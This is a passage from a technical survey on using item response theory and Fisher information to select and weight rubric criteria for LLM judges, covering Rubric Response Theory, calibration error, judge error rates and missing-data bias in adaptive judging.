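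Selection by information can also do worse than random selection. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 after 3,000. One reason may be that Spagliardi and colleagues had only 19 models from which to estimate the parameters of more than 11,000 questions. The benchmark also covers seven categories of safety, and a single scale may not describe them all.

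Static selection also has practical advantages. Everyone can use the same set, whereas an adaptive subset may not represent the full benchmark and its scores may need correcting, as the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns. *CalibratedRubric* uses information to choose a fixed bank of criteria.

### Rubric Response Theory

Rubric Response Theory (RRT), a method from Yazdani and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to use Fisher information on rubric criteria. It provides the reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes eight responses to each prompt, and a judge grades each response separately on each criterion. Ordinary training in their experiments uses the share of criteria each response passes as the reward. In both cases, the training algorithm then rescales the rewards within the group of eight, so only relative differences count.

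RRT predicts a and b for a new rubric from the text of the prompt and the criterion. A language model turns the text into numbers, and two small networks calculate the parameters from them. Yazdani and colleagues fit these networks to verdicts on training prompts before the main training begins. This fitting takes roughly one to eight hours on one GPU per dataset.

Given a and b, RRT computes the most probable θ for each response from its whole pattern of verdicts, with the same standard normal prior as in the chest-pain example, and uses that estimate as the reward.

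RRT uses the cumulative normal curve in place of the logistic one, so the information formula changes too. With u = a(θ − b), it is

I = a²φ(u)²/(Φ(u)(1 − Φ(u)))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at u and Φ is the area to its left. The peak is still at θ = b, but its height is 2a²/π, or about 0.64a², instead of 0.25a². This isn't extra information, because a is on a different scale. At its midpoint, a normal curve with discrimination a is as steep as a logistic curve with discrimination 1.6a, and those two curves have the same peak information.

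The change of curve has a larger effect on the reward. Under the normal curve, passing a hard criterion raises the estimate more than passing an easy one with the same discrimination, and failing an easy one lowers it more. In a test with every discrimination parameter a set to 1, the normal curve separated 83.3% of the pairs of medical responses that passed the same number of criteria, and 39.3% of such pairs in science. The logistic curve left all of them tied. Neither curve ranked a response with fewer passes above one with more.

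Under the logistic curve, the push from a single verdict can never exceed *a*, but under the normal curve it has no limit. A judge who wrongly fails a good response on a very easy criterion can then lower that response's score a lot.

The networks can also keep learning. As the model improves, it starts to satisfy criteria it used to fail, so old difficulty estimates go out of date. After each training step, RRT holds the estimated qualities fixed and adjusts the networks so their predictions better fit the new verdicts. The next step estimates quality with the adjusted parameters. This is an online version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Updating raised the correlation between predicted and actual pass rates at the following step from 0.58 to 0.60.

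To reduce judging, RRT selects criteria by their information summed over the eight responses, and stops after using a set share of the rubric. Suppose four of eight chest-pain replies pass B and four fail. With the logistic values from the table, C's total information is 2.02 and A's is 1.41, so RRT judges all eight replies on C next, although A would be more informative about the four that failed. RRT would choose A only if at least seven of the eight had failed B. Judging all the replies on the same criteria keeps their scores comparable, but summing the information loses much of the benefit of adapting. The sum also gives no extra weight to responses whose quality is still uncertain, a weakness it shares with the plain totals in the safety benchmarks.

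### How much judging it saves

Yazdani and colleagues first tested selection on verdicts they already had. They looked for the smallest share of the rubric at which the rescaled rewards still correlated at 0.95 with the rewards from full judging. The table shows the share of criteria that could be left unjudged under each rule, averaged over four datasets: two of medical and science prompts, a second science set, and RubricBench.

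| Selection rule | Responses from trained models | Responses from models before training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Highest discrimination | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Static (information at θ = 0) | 19.3% | 19.6% |
| Adaptive | 21.0% | 18.5% |

Both rules based on information skip about twice as many criteria as random selection. Difficulty accounts for most of the gain, because ranking by discrimination alone does little better than random selection. Adapting to the verdicts adds only 1.7 percentage points on trained models and loses 1.1 on untrained ones. That loss comes entirely from RubricBench, where static selection skipped 19.9% of criteria and adaptive selection skipped 14.7%. On the other three datasets, adaptive selection matched or slightly beat static selection.

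Yazdani and colleagues see the difference between the two columns as a reason to adapt judging as the model changes. It may be one, but a static order could also keep up with the model if it were recalculated periodically at the model's current average quality instead of at zero, an option they didn't test.

A reduction of about a fifth is also small compared with what might be possible. Depending on the dataset and the model, 52% to 81% of the criteria got the same verdict for all eight responses. Such criteria don't affect the comparison under the pass share, so a rule that could identify them in advance would skip more than half of the judging. RRT's own rewards are a little more complicated, because a shared verdict can change the gaps between the responses' rewards.

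The next experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, and varied the share of the rubric that was judged. In these RRT runs, the networks that predicted a and b stayed fixed during training. The scores are average pass rates on test prompts.

| Training reward | Criteria judged | Average pass share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (pass share) | all | 73.8% |
| Ordinary, random selection | 50% | 71.4% |
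| RRT | all | 75.2% |
| RRT, adaptive selection | 95% | 75.1% |
| RRT, adaptive selection | 80% | 74.9% |
| RRT, adaptive selection | 50% | 73.9% |
| RRT, random selection | 50% | 73.2% |

RRT scores 1.4 points higher than ordinary training when both use every criterion, but it loses 1.3 points when it judges only half of them. The headline result, that RRT with half the criteria stays within 0.1 points of ordinary training with full judging, combines these two effects. The gain from the better scoring method offsets the loss from judging less. Skipping only a fifth of the criteria loses 0.3 points, which is a much better tradeoff.

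Adaptive selection beat random selection by 0.7 points at the same budget, but each condition had only one training run. The confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts, not between runs, so repeating the training could easily change a difference of this size. No training run used static selection.

The gain from RRT's scoring also depends on the model. With the networks updating during training, RRT raised the share of criteria satisfied by 1.7 points on Qwen3.5-4B, with larger gains on criteria that the untrained model usually failed. It was 0.2 points behind ordinary training on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 ahead on Llama-3.1-8B. Judging only half the criteria would probably make RRT worse than ordinary training for those two models, since they have little or no gain to offset the loss from judging fewer criteria.

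RRT's models did well even on a measure that RRT, unlike ordinary training, does not optimise directly. They also wrote shorter responses in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the gains don't come from padding.

Judging was the slowest part of each training step, and halving the number of criteria reduced the median judging time on medical prompts from 1,457 seconds to 735. The whole step became 23.5% shorter on medical prompts and 28.7% shorter on science prompts. RRT's calculations took less than three seconds per step.

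These times depend on the set-up, which allowed eight judge requests at once. The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria per prompt, so a laboratory that could send every request at once could finish full judging in one round. Adaptive selection at half budget would still need about 15 rounds because, unlike static selection, it has to wait for the previous verdicts before each choice. It would save money but could take longer than full judging.

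### What the judge's inconsistency does to it

Yazdani and colleagues had their judge, GPT-5.5, grade the same criterion on the same response three times. Across all models and datasets, only 1.27% of verdicts differed from the majority of their three. In a separate sample, two verdicts agreed 94.9% of the time overall, but only 88.9% of the time on criteria that between 10% and 90% of responses satisfied. An adaptive rule based on Fisher information favours these criteria, so the verdicts it collects are likely to be noisier than the average verdict on the same rubric.

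They then checked whether the ranking of responses stays the same despite this inconsistency. Averaged over three datasets, RRT ranked 59.5% of response pairs without a tie and in the same order when the judge graded them again, compared with 54.1% for the pass share. Much of the advantage came from fewer ties. The test used parameters fitted to 48 responses per rubric rather than predicted from text, so RRT may be less stable in actual training.

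When artificial random errors affected 30% of the criteria, RRT's rewards stayed closer to the error-free ones than an unweighted pass share did, by 5.1 points on a 100-point similarity scale. The model can estimate low discrimination for these criteria and give them less weight. When the artificial errors instead made the judge too lenient towards longer responses, RRT did worse than the unweighted pass share by 1.2 points. This leniency raises many verdicts on the same response together, as higher quality does, so the model can't distinguish the two. Repeated grading by one judge can't reveal the bias either, since the judge is likely to make the same mistake each time.

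### Whether the criteria share one quality

Near-duplicate criteria break local independence, and a rule that maximises information will select duplicates of its best criteria. Suppose someone adds "mentions likely causes", a near-copy of B with the same a and b, to the chest-pain rubric. After a pass on B, the copy has an information of 0.49 and C has 0.33, so the loop picks the copy. If the judge always gives both the same verdict, the second pass adds no evidence, but the estimate still rises from 0.49 to 0.74 and the calculated uncertainty falls from 0.82 to 0.74.

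Yazdani and colleagues looked for this problem by fitting the model to 48 responses per prompt and checking what dependence remained between pairs of criteria. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, 18.5% showed more dependence than the model allows, compared with 11.2% expected by chance. Among the least similar pairs, the rate equaled the one expected by chance. Duplicates are a real but limited problem, and removing criteria with similar wording before selection should solve much of it.

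They also report that the estimated quality explains 73% to 85% of the dependence between criteria. This isn't strong support for a single shared quality, because there was little dependence to explain. The average correlation between the verdicts on two criteria was only 0.09, counting just the criteria whose verdicts varied.

In another test, they split each rubric randomly in half and ranked the same responses with each half. On medical prompts, the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.27 whether responses were scored by pass share or by RRT. On the second science set, RRT raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.28, a clear improvement but still low agreement. The winning response can therefore depend heavily on which half of the rubric the judge sees.

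The results were similar for predicting a hidden verdict. When RRT estimated quality from the other verdicts and predicted which responses would pass a given criterion, it ranked a passing response above a failing one 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A plain average of the other verdicts did equally well. RRT had an advantage only when the test also mixed different criteria together, because it predicts each criterion's difficulty from its text. The accuracy of those predictions is limited, with a rank correlation between predicted difficulty and actual failure rate of 0.38 to 0.48.

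Yazdani and colleagues restrict their method to rubrics whose criteria all indicate one quality, and they suggest using several latent qualities where a rubric contains explicit trade-offs. RRT requires every a to be positive, so it assumes that better responses are always more likely to satisfy each criterion. This assumption might not hold for chest-pain replies. If replies that list more causes also tend to use more medical terms, a reply that satisfies one of A and B is less likely to satisfy the other, and no single value of θ can describe its quality on both.

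## Errors in criterion parameters and in judges' verdicts

The information formula treats a criterion's difficulty and discrimination as known and every verdict as correct. In practice, both parameters are estimates from limited data, and judges make mistakes. These errors don't simply average out, because the adaptive loop picks the criterion with the highest estimated information and uses each verdict to choose the next criterion.

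### Estimating difficulty and discrimination

Calibration starts with a table of verdicts, with a row for each response and a column for each criterion. In most published work, the rows are AI systems. Nobody can observe latent quality, θ, so the fitting program has to estimate the criterion parameters without it. The usual method, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that θ has a normal distribution in the calibration group and finds the values of a and b that make the whole table most probable. Roughly, a criterion's difficulty comes from how many responses pass it, and its discrimination comes from how closely its verdicts follow the verdicts on the other criteria.

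Discrimination (a) is harder to estimate than difficulty (b). Criterion B from the chest-pain rubric has a = 1.5 and b = 0. Even if θ were known exactly for every response, the standard error of a would be about 0.85 with 15 responses, 0.47 with 48, 0.23 with 200 and 0.10 with 1,000. The standard error of b would be about half as large. Information depends on the square of a, which magnifies the error. If 48 responses give an estimate of a that is one standard error too high, B's peak information appears to be 0.97 when it is really 0.56.

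### Why the best-looking criteria disappoint

Criteria rank at the top by estimated information either because they are sharp or because a lucky pattern of verdicts makes them seem sharp. Van der Linden and Glas (2001), in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, describe adaptive testing as a case of choosing the best subset of variables, where the chosen subset usually looks better than it is. Psychometricians call this capitalisation on chance.

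Suppose a pool has 20 criteria, all as good as B, and a developer calibrates them on 48 responses. If the errors in a are normally distributed, the five criteria with the highest estimates will have an average estimated discrimination of about 2.07, and their calculated peak information will be almost twice the true value. Selecting these five gains the developer nothing, but the calculated standard error will make the gain look large.

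Even very small calibration errors have a noticeable effect when the pool is large. Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019), in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, give an example with 100 copies of one item, whose discrimination of 1.4 has a standard error of 0.05. Choosing the ten copies with the highest estimated information overstates the test's information by 20%.

In *Computerized Adaptive Testing: The Capitalization on Chance Problem*, Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012) simulated adaptive tests of 20 to 40 items from pools of 197 and 788 items, with calibration samples of 500 to 2,000 examinees. Over broad ranges of ability, the estimated precision was up to 40% too high, so an adaptive test that stops at a target standard error would stop too early. The actual errors in the ability estimates were much less affected. The overstatement of precision was worse with smaller calibration samples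 and with larger pools relative to the length of the test. In earlier simulations that Olea and colleagues summarise, van der Linden and Glas found that a pool of 1,200 items for a 20-item test could produce larger errors in ability than a smaller pool.

Rubrics have an advantage here, because chance has less effect on the selection when choosing 10 criteria from 20 than when choosing 20 items from 788. But rubrics' calibration samples are far smaller than 500.

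Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in real AI data in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They tested up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, split the models randomly into two halves, and fitted the two-parameter model to each half separately. They took the 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in one half and checked the estimates for the same questions in the other. The questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar benchmark.

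Part of the reason is that some estimates have no upper limit. If every model above a certain ability passes a question and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows until the program stops. In a small group this can easily happen by chance. Suppose three of six models pass a criterion at random. There is a 1 in 20 chance that they are the three best models, in which case a criterion unrelated to ability appears to discriminate perfectly. A pool of 1,000 such criteria would have about 50 that look this good by chance, and a rule that maximises information would choose them first.

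### Priors, held-out data and simpler models

A prior on discrimination makes extreme values less credible unless the data strongly support them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept of each question's curve. The share of discrimination that the top 25 questions kept rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, while most other estimates hardly changed. The priors removed more than half of the loss on both benchmarks, but the top questions were still noticeably less discriminating in the other half of the models than they had first appeared.

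Held-out data can remove the remaining bias. One approach is to calibrate every criterion twice, on separate groups of responses, and use the first set of parameters to choose criteria and the second to score responses. A chance pattern in the first group can still lead to a poor choice of criterion, but it can't inflate the parameter estimates from the second group. The drawback is that each calibration uses only half the data.

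Another remedy is to use the one-parameter model, which gives every criterion the same discrimination, a. The most informative criterion is then always the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of θ, so selection cannot favour criteria with overestimated discriminations. In simulations by Willse that Olea and colleagues describe, choosing items by difficulty alone gave essentially unbiased estimates of information. But this method ignores real differences in discrimination, and other simulations they cite found larger measurement errors as a result.

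A developer can also keep the two-parameter model and penalise uncertainty. Veldkamp and Verschoor subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each item's estimated information, with the largest deductions for the items that look best. The benefit in their simulations was smaller than they had expected. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) describes a Bayesian method that includes parameter uncertainty in the information criterion, so that a high estimate based on few contrasting answers counts for less.

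### How many systems a calibration needs

With very few examinees, the two-parameter model may not give usable estimates. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an attempt with 15 models. A penalty on extreme discriminations kept them within reasonable bounds, but the other estimates became extreme instead. Estimated abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 on a scale where nearly all should lie between −3 and 3, and the fit never converged. A one-parameter fit to the same data did converge. The paper cites a classical recommendation of at least 200 examinees for a stable two-parameter fit.

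The shape of the ability distribution matters too. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, took item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks and simulated new data under 18,000 conditions, so they could compare each estimate with the true value. They used three response models and four estimation tools: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network.

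The classical estimators could become computationally infeasible on large benchmarks. More scalable tools could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when their abilities weren't normally distributed. Tests for humans usually have thousands of examinees, with a fairly smooth spread of ability. AI benchmarks have far fewer examinees and more items, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered.

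Clusters of systems make a criterion's difficulty and slope hard to estimate. If half the systems are weak, half are strong and none are in between, a criterion that separates the two groups could have its difficulty anywhere in the gap, and the data can't show how steep its curve is there. Responses sampled from one model during reward training may instead be too close together in quality to provide much information about very easy or very hard criteria.

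One precaution is to choose the calibration group deliberately. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranks models by overall capability, divides the ranking into roughly equal intervals to get a diverse group, and runs each model up to 32 times on every question. It also checks that the fitting procedure has converged before using its results. These checks would catch a failure like the one with 15 models, but not the ordinary overestimation of the top criteria, which also occurs when the fit converges.

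### CalibratedRubric: a compact bank of criteria

*CalibratedRubric* applies several of these remedies to rubrics. It starts with a pool of criteria for each query and collects verdicts from several judges on the answers of several AI systems. From these it builds a smaller bank of criteria that should rank the systems in the same order. *CalibratedRubric* calls its method "task-adaptive" because the scoring rule depends on the type of task, but the bank stays fixed after calibration and doesn't adapt to individual responses.

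The first step is an agreement filter, which removes criteria that judges apply inconsistently. For each criterion, the filter counts the answers on which all judges gave the same verdict and calculates

(1 + answers with full agreement) / (2 + all answers judged)

The estimated agreement rate is the posterior mean of a Beta distribution with a uniform prior. With 15 systems and a threshold of 0.80, a criterion is kept if the judges agree on 13 of the 15 answers (14/17 = 0.82) and dropped if they agree on only 12 (13/17 = 0.76).

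An earlier method kept a criterion only if the judges agreed on every answer, which becomes less likely as systems are added. With three judges and ten systems, it kept about a quarter of the criteria. If the judges' errors are independent and equally common on all criteria, this implies an error rate of about 4.5%, and only 6.5% of criteria would pass with 20 systems and 0.4% with 40. The new filter avoids this steep drop. With only six systems, though, a threshold of 0.80 still requires agreement on every answer, because agreement on five of six gives 6/8 = 0.75.

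On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, the filter raised agreement between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. It leaves out the criteria on which the judges disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge, so agreement could rise without the judges becoming more accurate on any given criterion. On two sets of financial tasks, the same threshold kept only 286 of 624 criteria in one and 81 of 195 in the other.

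The filter also can't detect an error that all the judges share. On JudgmentBench, the model judges passed between 55.6% and 62.9% of cases, while only 47.1% passed according to the human labels. Judges that are too lenient in the same way agree with each other and pass the filter. The filter needs at least three judges to be useful, and it produced no gain on the two benchmarks with only two judges.

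CalibratedRubric then fits the response curves with the two-parameter model, using a standard normal prior on θ and a log-normal prior on discrimination that puts 95% of its weight between about 0.4 and 2.7. It also compares this model with simpler and richer ones on six blocks of data, using AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. The one-parameter model did best on both measures in five of the six blocks. In the sixth, the legal block, the two-parameter model did best on AIC and the one-parameter model on BIC.

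The five blocks don't show that rubric criteria all discriminate equally well, because each block had only 15 or six systems, which left at most 15 verdicts to support each extra discrimination parameter. With 192 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could reject equal discrimination on all eight of their benchmarks. Those benchmarks used safety questions rather than rubric criteria, but the simplest explanation for the contrast is that the five blocks had too few systems to reveal differences in discrimination. CalibratedRubric's developers accept that its gains come mainly from matching difficulty to the systems, not from precise knowledge of each criterion's discrimination.

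The last step is to choose the bank. Simply taking the criteria with the most total information can pile them up at one level of quality, as happened with the fixed sets in the safety benchmarks. CalibratedRubric instead adds one criterion at a time, each chosen to increase the following sum as much as possible:

U = Σ π(θ) log(1 + I(θ))

Here I(θ) is the total information of the criteria chosen so far, and π(θ) is the weight of each of 41 quality levels under a normal distribution. Because of the logarithm, a criterion adds less at levels where the bank already has more information. A criterion with information 0.5 adds log 1.5 = 0.41 at a level where the bank has none, but only 0.10 where the bank already has 4. This greedy method reaches at least 63% of the highest U for a bank of that size, provided local independence holds. The developers have not tested local independence, so near-duplicates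 could still get into the bank.

### The split-half test

To test the bank, the developers randomly split the criteria in half 20 times. Each time, they chose a bank from one half and compared its ranking of the systems with the ranking from all the criteria in the other half. Using separate halves prevents shared criteria from inflating the agreement between the two rankings.

On financial decision-support tasks, the greedy method needed 49 criteria to reach a rank correlation of 0.95, while random selection needed 131. The greedy method needed 28 on financial evidence-reasoning tasks, compared with 51 for random selection, and 43 to 273 in the other blocks, compared with 142 to 1,226. Most of this gain comes from using information to choose criteria. On a measure that averages the rank correlation over banks of different sizes, the greedy method scored 0.083 higher than random selection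 on the decision-support tasks, but only 0.008 higher than simply ranking criteria by information.

The split separates only the criteria, so the same 15 systems supplied the verdicts for calibrating the financial criteria and for scoring the bank. If a criterion's verdicts happened to match the overall order of those systems, its estimated discrimination would be high, and the same verdicts would then help the bank reproduce that order. The 49 criteria may not be enough to place a sixteenth system equally well, because its verdicts would be new. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this problem by using 75% of their models to choose questions and the other 25% to test the choice.

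The bank is also worse at distinguishing individual answers. In the legal block, the examinees were 1,314 outputs instead of a few systems, and the method could reliably tell apart only 9.8% of pairs. That block is the closest of the six to grading individual examples, so the reduction from 131 to 49 is weak evidence of how many criteria are needed to grade a single response.

### What judge errors do to the response curve

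Suppose a judge passes a criterion that the response fails with probability f (a false accept) and fails one that the response satisfies with probability r (a false reject). If the response truly satisfies the criterion with probability P, the judge passes it with probability

P* = f + (1 − f − r)P

The observed curve is flatter than the true one. It never falls below f or rises above 1 − r, however bad or good the response is. The slope shrinks by a factor of 1 − f − r, so the information in the verdict becomes

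I* = (1 − f − r)² P′² / (P*(1 − P*))

where P′ is the slope of the true curve. The table shows how much of the original information remains for two judges. One makes 10% errors in each direction. The other has the error rates that Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic: 10.4% false accepts and 0.1% false rejects.

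| Chance that the response satisfies the criterion | Information kept with 10% errors each way | Information kept with Zhu's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 53% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 64% | 81% |
| 0.80 | 53% | 87% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 87% |

When errors are equally common in both directions, they most affect criteria with a predictable outcome, because only a surprising verdict on these criteria is informative, and surprising verdicts are the most likely to be wrong. A lenient judge is mainly a problem on hard criteria. An average chest-pain reply has a 4% chance of handling the user's medication correctly (criterion E), but a judge with Zhu's error rates would pass it 14% of the time. Only about 28% of those passes would be correct.

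Real error rates can be much higher than 10%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three recent low-cost models agreed with the majority of human raters on 70% to 80% of HealthBench criteria. If every disagreement were a judge error, and errors were equally common in both directions, a criterion at P = 0.5 would keep about a sixth to a third of its information. Some of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguous criteria, so the true loss may be smaller.

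A curve estimated from a judge's own verdicts already includes some of this flattening, usually as a lower value of a. The parameters therefore describe a criterion as applied by a particular judge, and a developer who switches judges needs to recalibrate. Adding a floor and a ceiling to the curve gives the four-parameter model used in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, which has the same form as the formula for P*. But verdicts alone are rarely enough to estimate the extra parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a floor improved AIC on only one of their eight benchmarks, and adding both improved it on none. Comparing some of the judge's verdicts with human labels measures f and r more directly.

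### How an early wrong verdict misdirects the loop

Suppose a chest-pain reply satisfies A, B, C and D and fails only E. With correct verdicts on B and C, the estimate of θ is 0.93. If the judge wrongly fails the reply on B, the loop moves to A instead of C, and a pass on A brings the estimate only to −0.30, which is 1.23 lower.

Part of that loss comes from the wrong verdict itself, which would harm any test. With the fixed order B, C, the same mistake would give an estimate of 0.09, a loss of 0.84. The other 0.39 comes from the loop choosing a criterion that was too easy for such a good reply.

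The misdirection corrects itself if judging continues. The third criterion is C, and passing it raises the estimate to 0.20. Once the judge has checked all five criteria, their order no longer matters, but the wrong verdict still counts, so the final estimate is 0.18 instead of 0.87.

A simple approximation explains the remaining gap. Reversing one verdict changes the slope of the log-likelihood in θ by a, so the estimate moves by about a/(1 + I), where I is the total information from all verdicts and the 1 comes from the prior. For B, this shift is 1.5/2.17, or 0.69. With 20 criteria as informative as B is at its peak, one wrong verdict would move the estimate by only 0.12. Wrong verdicts on sharp criteria move the estimate most, and a rule that maximises information tends to choose those criteria first.

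Correcting a mistaken verdict therefore requires enough further verdicts and a pool that still has criteria near the response's true quality. A stopping rule based on the standard error gives little protection, because the calculated standard error shrinks with each verdict, correct or not. Later mistakes must also be independent of the first. If the judge overlooked a paragraph of the response, it may fail the response on every criterion that depends on that paragraph, and each new verdict will seem to confirm the first.

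Asking the judge again about a surprising early verdict takes one extra call but catches only random errors, and even a second judge may repeat a consistent misreading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. On the verdicts where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent.

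### Measuring a judge's reliability

A measure of reliability can depend more on the responses than on the judge. Zhu's study tested this with 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Zhu built every answer to include some claims and omit others, often replacing an omitted claim with a similar but irrelevant sentence, so the correct verdict on each claim was known. The judge returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

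Zhu then calculated KR-20, a classical reliability coefficient based on how consistently a test's items rank the examinees. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the perfect verdicts, so the low value does not show that the judge was unreliable. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

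The near-tie was also partly coincidental. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to 0.470 on average, but the judge's actual errors clustered by question and within responses, which raised it again. Errors that recur within a response look like differences in quality between responses, as uniform leniency towards longer responses did in the noise tests of Rubric Response Theory.

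The same objection applies to some measures from item response theory. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how sensitive judges are to wording by giving them versions of the same prompt with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms, and estimating a separate response curve for each version. They also require a marginal reliability of at least 0.7, defined as the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average squared uncertainty. If the average squared uncertainty is 0.3, a judge passes with a reliability of 0.77 when the estimated qualities of the responses have a variance of 1. The same judge fails with 0.63 when the responses are more similar and the variance is 0.5.

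Zhu recommends reporting false accepts and false rejects against correct labels, both overall and for each line of the checklist. In the science study, 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those 5 could remove more than a quarter of the errors. Reporting errors by line is especially useful for adaptive selection, which requires knowing which criteria a judge can apply accurately as well as how accurate the judge is on average.

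People's sense of which cases are hard to judge is a poor guide to which ones a model will judge unreliably. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared human ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of 17 open-weight models. They fitted a statistical model that accounts for the quality of each summary and the strictness of each rater, then measured how far the actual ratings fell from its predictions. Human experts and the larger models agreed fairly well on quality (rank correlation 0.69) but hardly at all on which cases produced erratic ratings (0.09). Across the full panels, the models had much more difficulty than people in judging factual consistency with the source, and less in judging coherence. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may have different weaknesses.

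### Judging criteria singly or together

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared judging one criterion per call with judging the whole rubric at once, using criteria from instruction-following benchmarks. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on failed ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Reasons before the verdict | One criterion at a time | Whole rubric at once |
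|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 69.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | yes | 77.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 75.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 82.2% | 70.4% |

Single judging also brought different judges' scores closer together. Three judges graded the same set of responses. Their scores ranged from 55% to 80% when they saw the whole rubric and gave no reasons, and from 62% to 74% when they judged one criterion at a time and explained their verdicts.

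The way Pan and colleagues built their benchmark probably exaggerates the gap between joint and individual judging. They had four models judge each whole rubric at once and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The correct labels also come from models that judged the criteria individually, and these labels matched human verdicts 85% of the time in a validation sample. The gap should be smaller on an ordinary rubric, where many criteria are easy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested both methods on nine human-labelled datasets and reached the same main conclusions with each method.

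Balanced accuracy is directly related to information, because 1 − f − r equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. With GPT-4.1's figures for verdicts with reasoning, a criterion at P = 0.5 keeps about 41% of its information when judged alone and 17% when judged with the rest. One separate verdict then provides about as much information as 2.5 joint ones, so judging 40% of a rubric's criteria separately would provide roughly as much information as judging all of them together. For Qwen2.5-32B, it would take 53% of the criteria. This calculation assumes that errors on different criteria are independent, which is doubtful for joint judging because of the halo effect.

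The choice also affects how much computation adaptive selection can save. Adaptive selection needs each verdict before it can choose the next criterion, so a system that already judges all the criteria in one call would need several calls instead, each including the response again. For a long response and a short rubric, this could take more computation than the single call, and the main reason to use the adaptive version would be the more accurate verdicts.

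## When selective judging biases a score

Choosing which criteria to judge can bias the score even if every criterion's parameters are right and the judge makes no mistakes. For example, grading a reply only on what it does well makes its score too high. Adaptive tests also choose questions according to how the examinee is doing, yet their designers analyse the answers as if the questions had been fixed in advance. Donald Rubin's 1976 theory of missing data explains when this is legitimate. In *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, Mislevy and Wu (1996) applied the theory to ability estimates from adaptive tests, and to time limits, skipped questions and questions that examinees choose. For a rubric, the missing data are the verdicts on criteria that the judge didn't assess.

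### Why the selection terms drop out

Let s₁ be the first criterion the system selects, x₁ the verdict on it, s₂ the next criterion, and so on. For a response of quality θ, the probability of the whole record is

p(s₁) × p(x₁ | s₁, θ) × p(s₂ | s₁, x₁) × p(x₂ | s₂, θ) × …

The selection terms, p(s₁) and p(s₂ | s₁, x₁), depend on earlier choices and verdicts but not on θ. They multiply the likelihood by the same constant at every value of θ, so they don't change which θ is most probable. In the chest-pain rubric, the adaptive loop always starts with B and continues with C after a pass, so both selection terms equal 1. A reply that passes B and fails C therefore gets an estimate of 0.26 whether the loop selected C or a developer picked B and C in advance. Picking at random among the five most informative items, as ATLAS does, makes each term 1/5, which also doesn't depend on θ.

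This is what makes selection ignorable, and it rests on several premises. One is that the choice uses only recorded verdicts. Rubin called this condition "missing at random", and Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn (2024), in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, write it as

p(m | y_obs, y_mis) = p(m | y_obs)

where m is the pattern of missing verdicts, y_obs the verdicts the judge gave, and y_mis those it would have given on the other criteria. Once we know the observed verdicts, the missing ones must tell us nothing more about which criteria the system skipped.

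The settings of the selection rule must also carry no information about θ. If a developer starts the loop with hard criteria for responses from a model with a good reputation, the starting point is evidence about quality. The developer can correct for this by including the model's reputation in the prior.

The remaining premises concern the verdict terms. The response curves must have the right shape and parameters (the errors described in the previous section break this premise), and the verdicts must be locally independent. When these premises fail, the selection terms still drop out, but the remaining likelihood is wrong. A fixed rubric would have the same problem, but adaptive selection can make it worse because it scores different responses using different faulty curves.

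### What the choice may depend on

A rule that selects criteria using only the prompt is safe for comparing replies to that prompt, since they are all graded on the same criteria. Pooling replies to different prompts is riskier. If the router selects criterion E for questions about medication, and those questions tend to get worse replies, then the selection of E suggests a lower θ even before the reply is graded on it, so the analysis has to account for the prompt.

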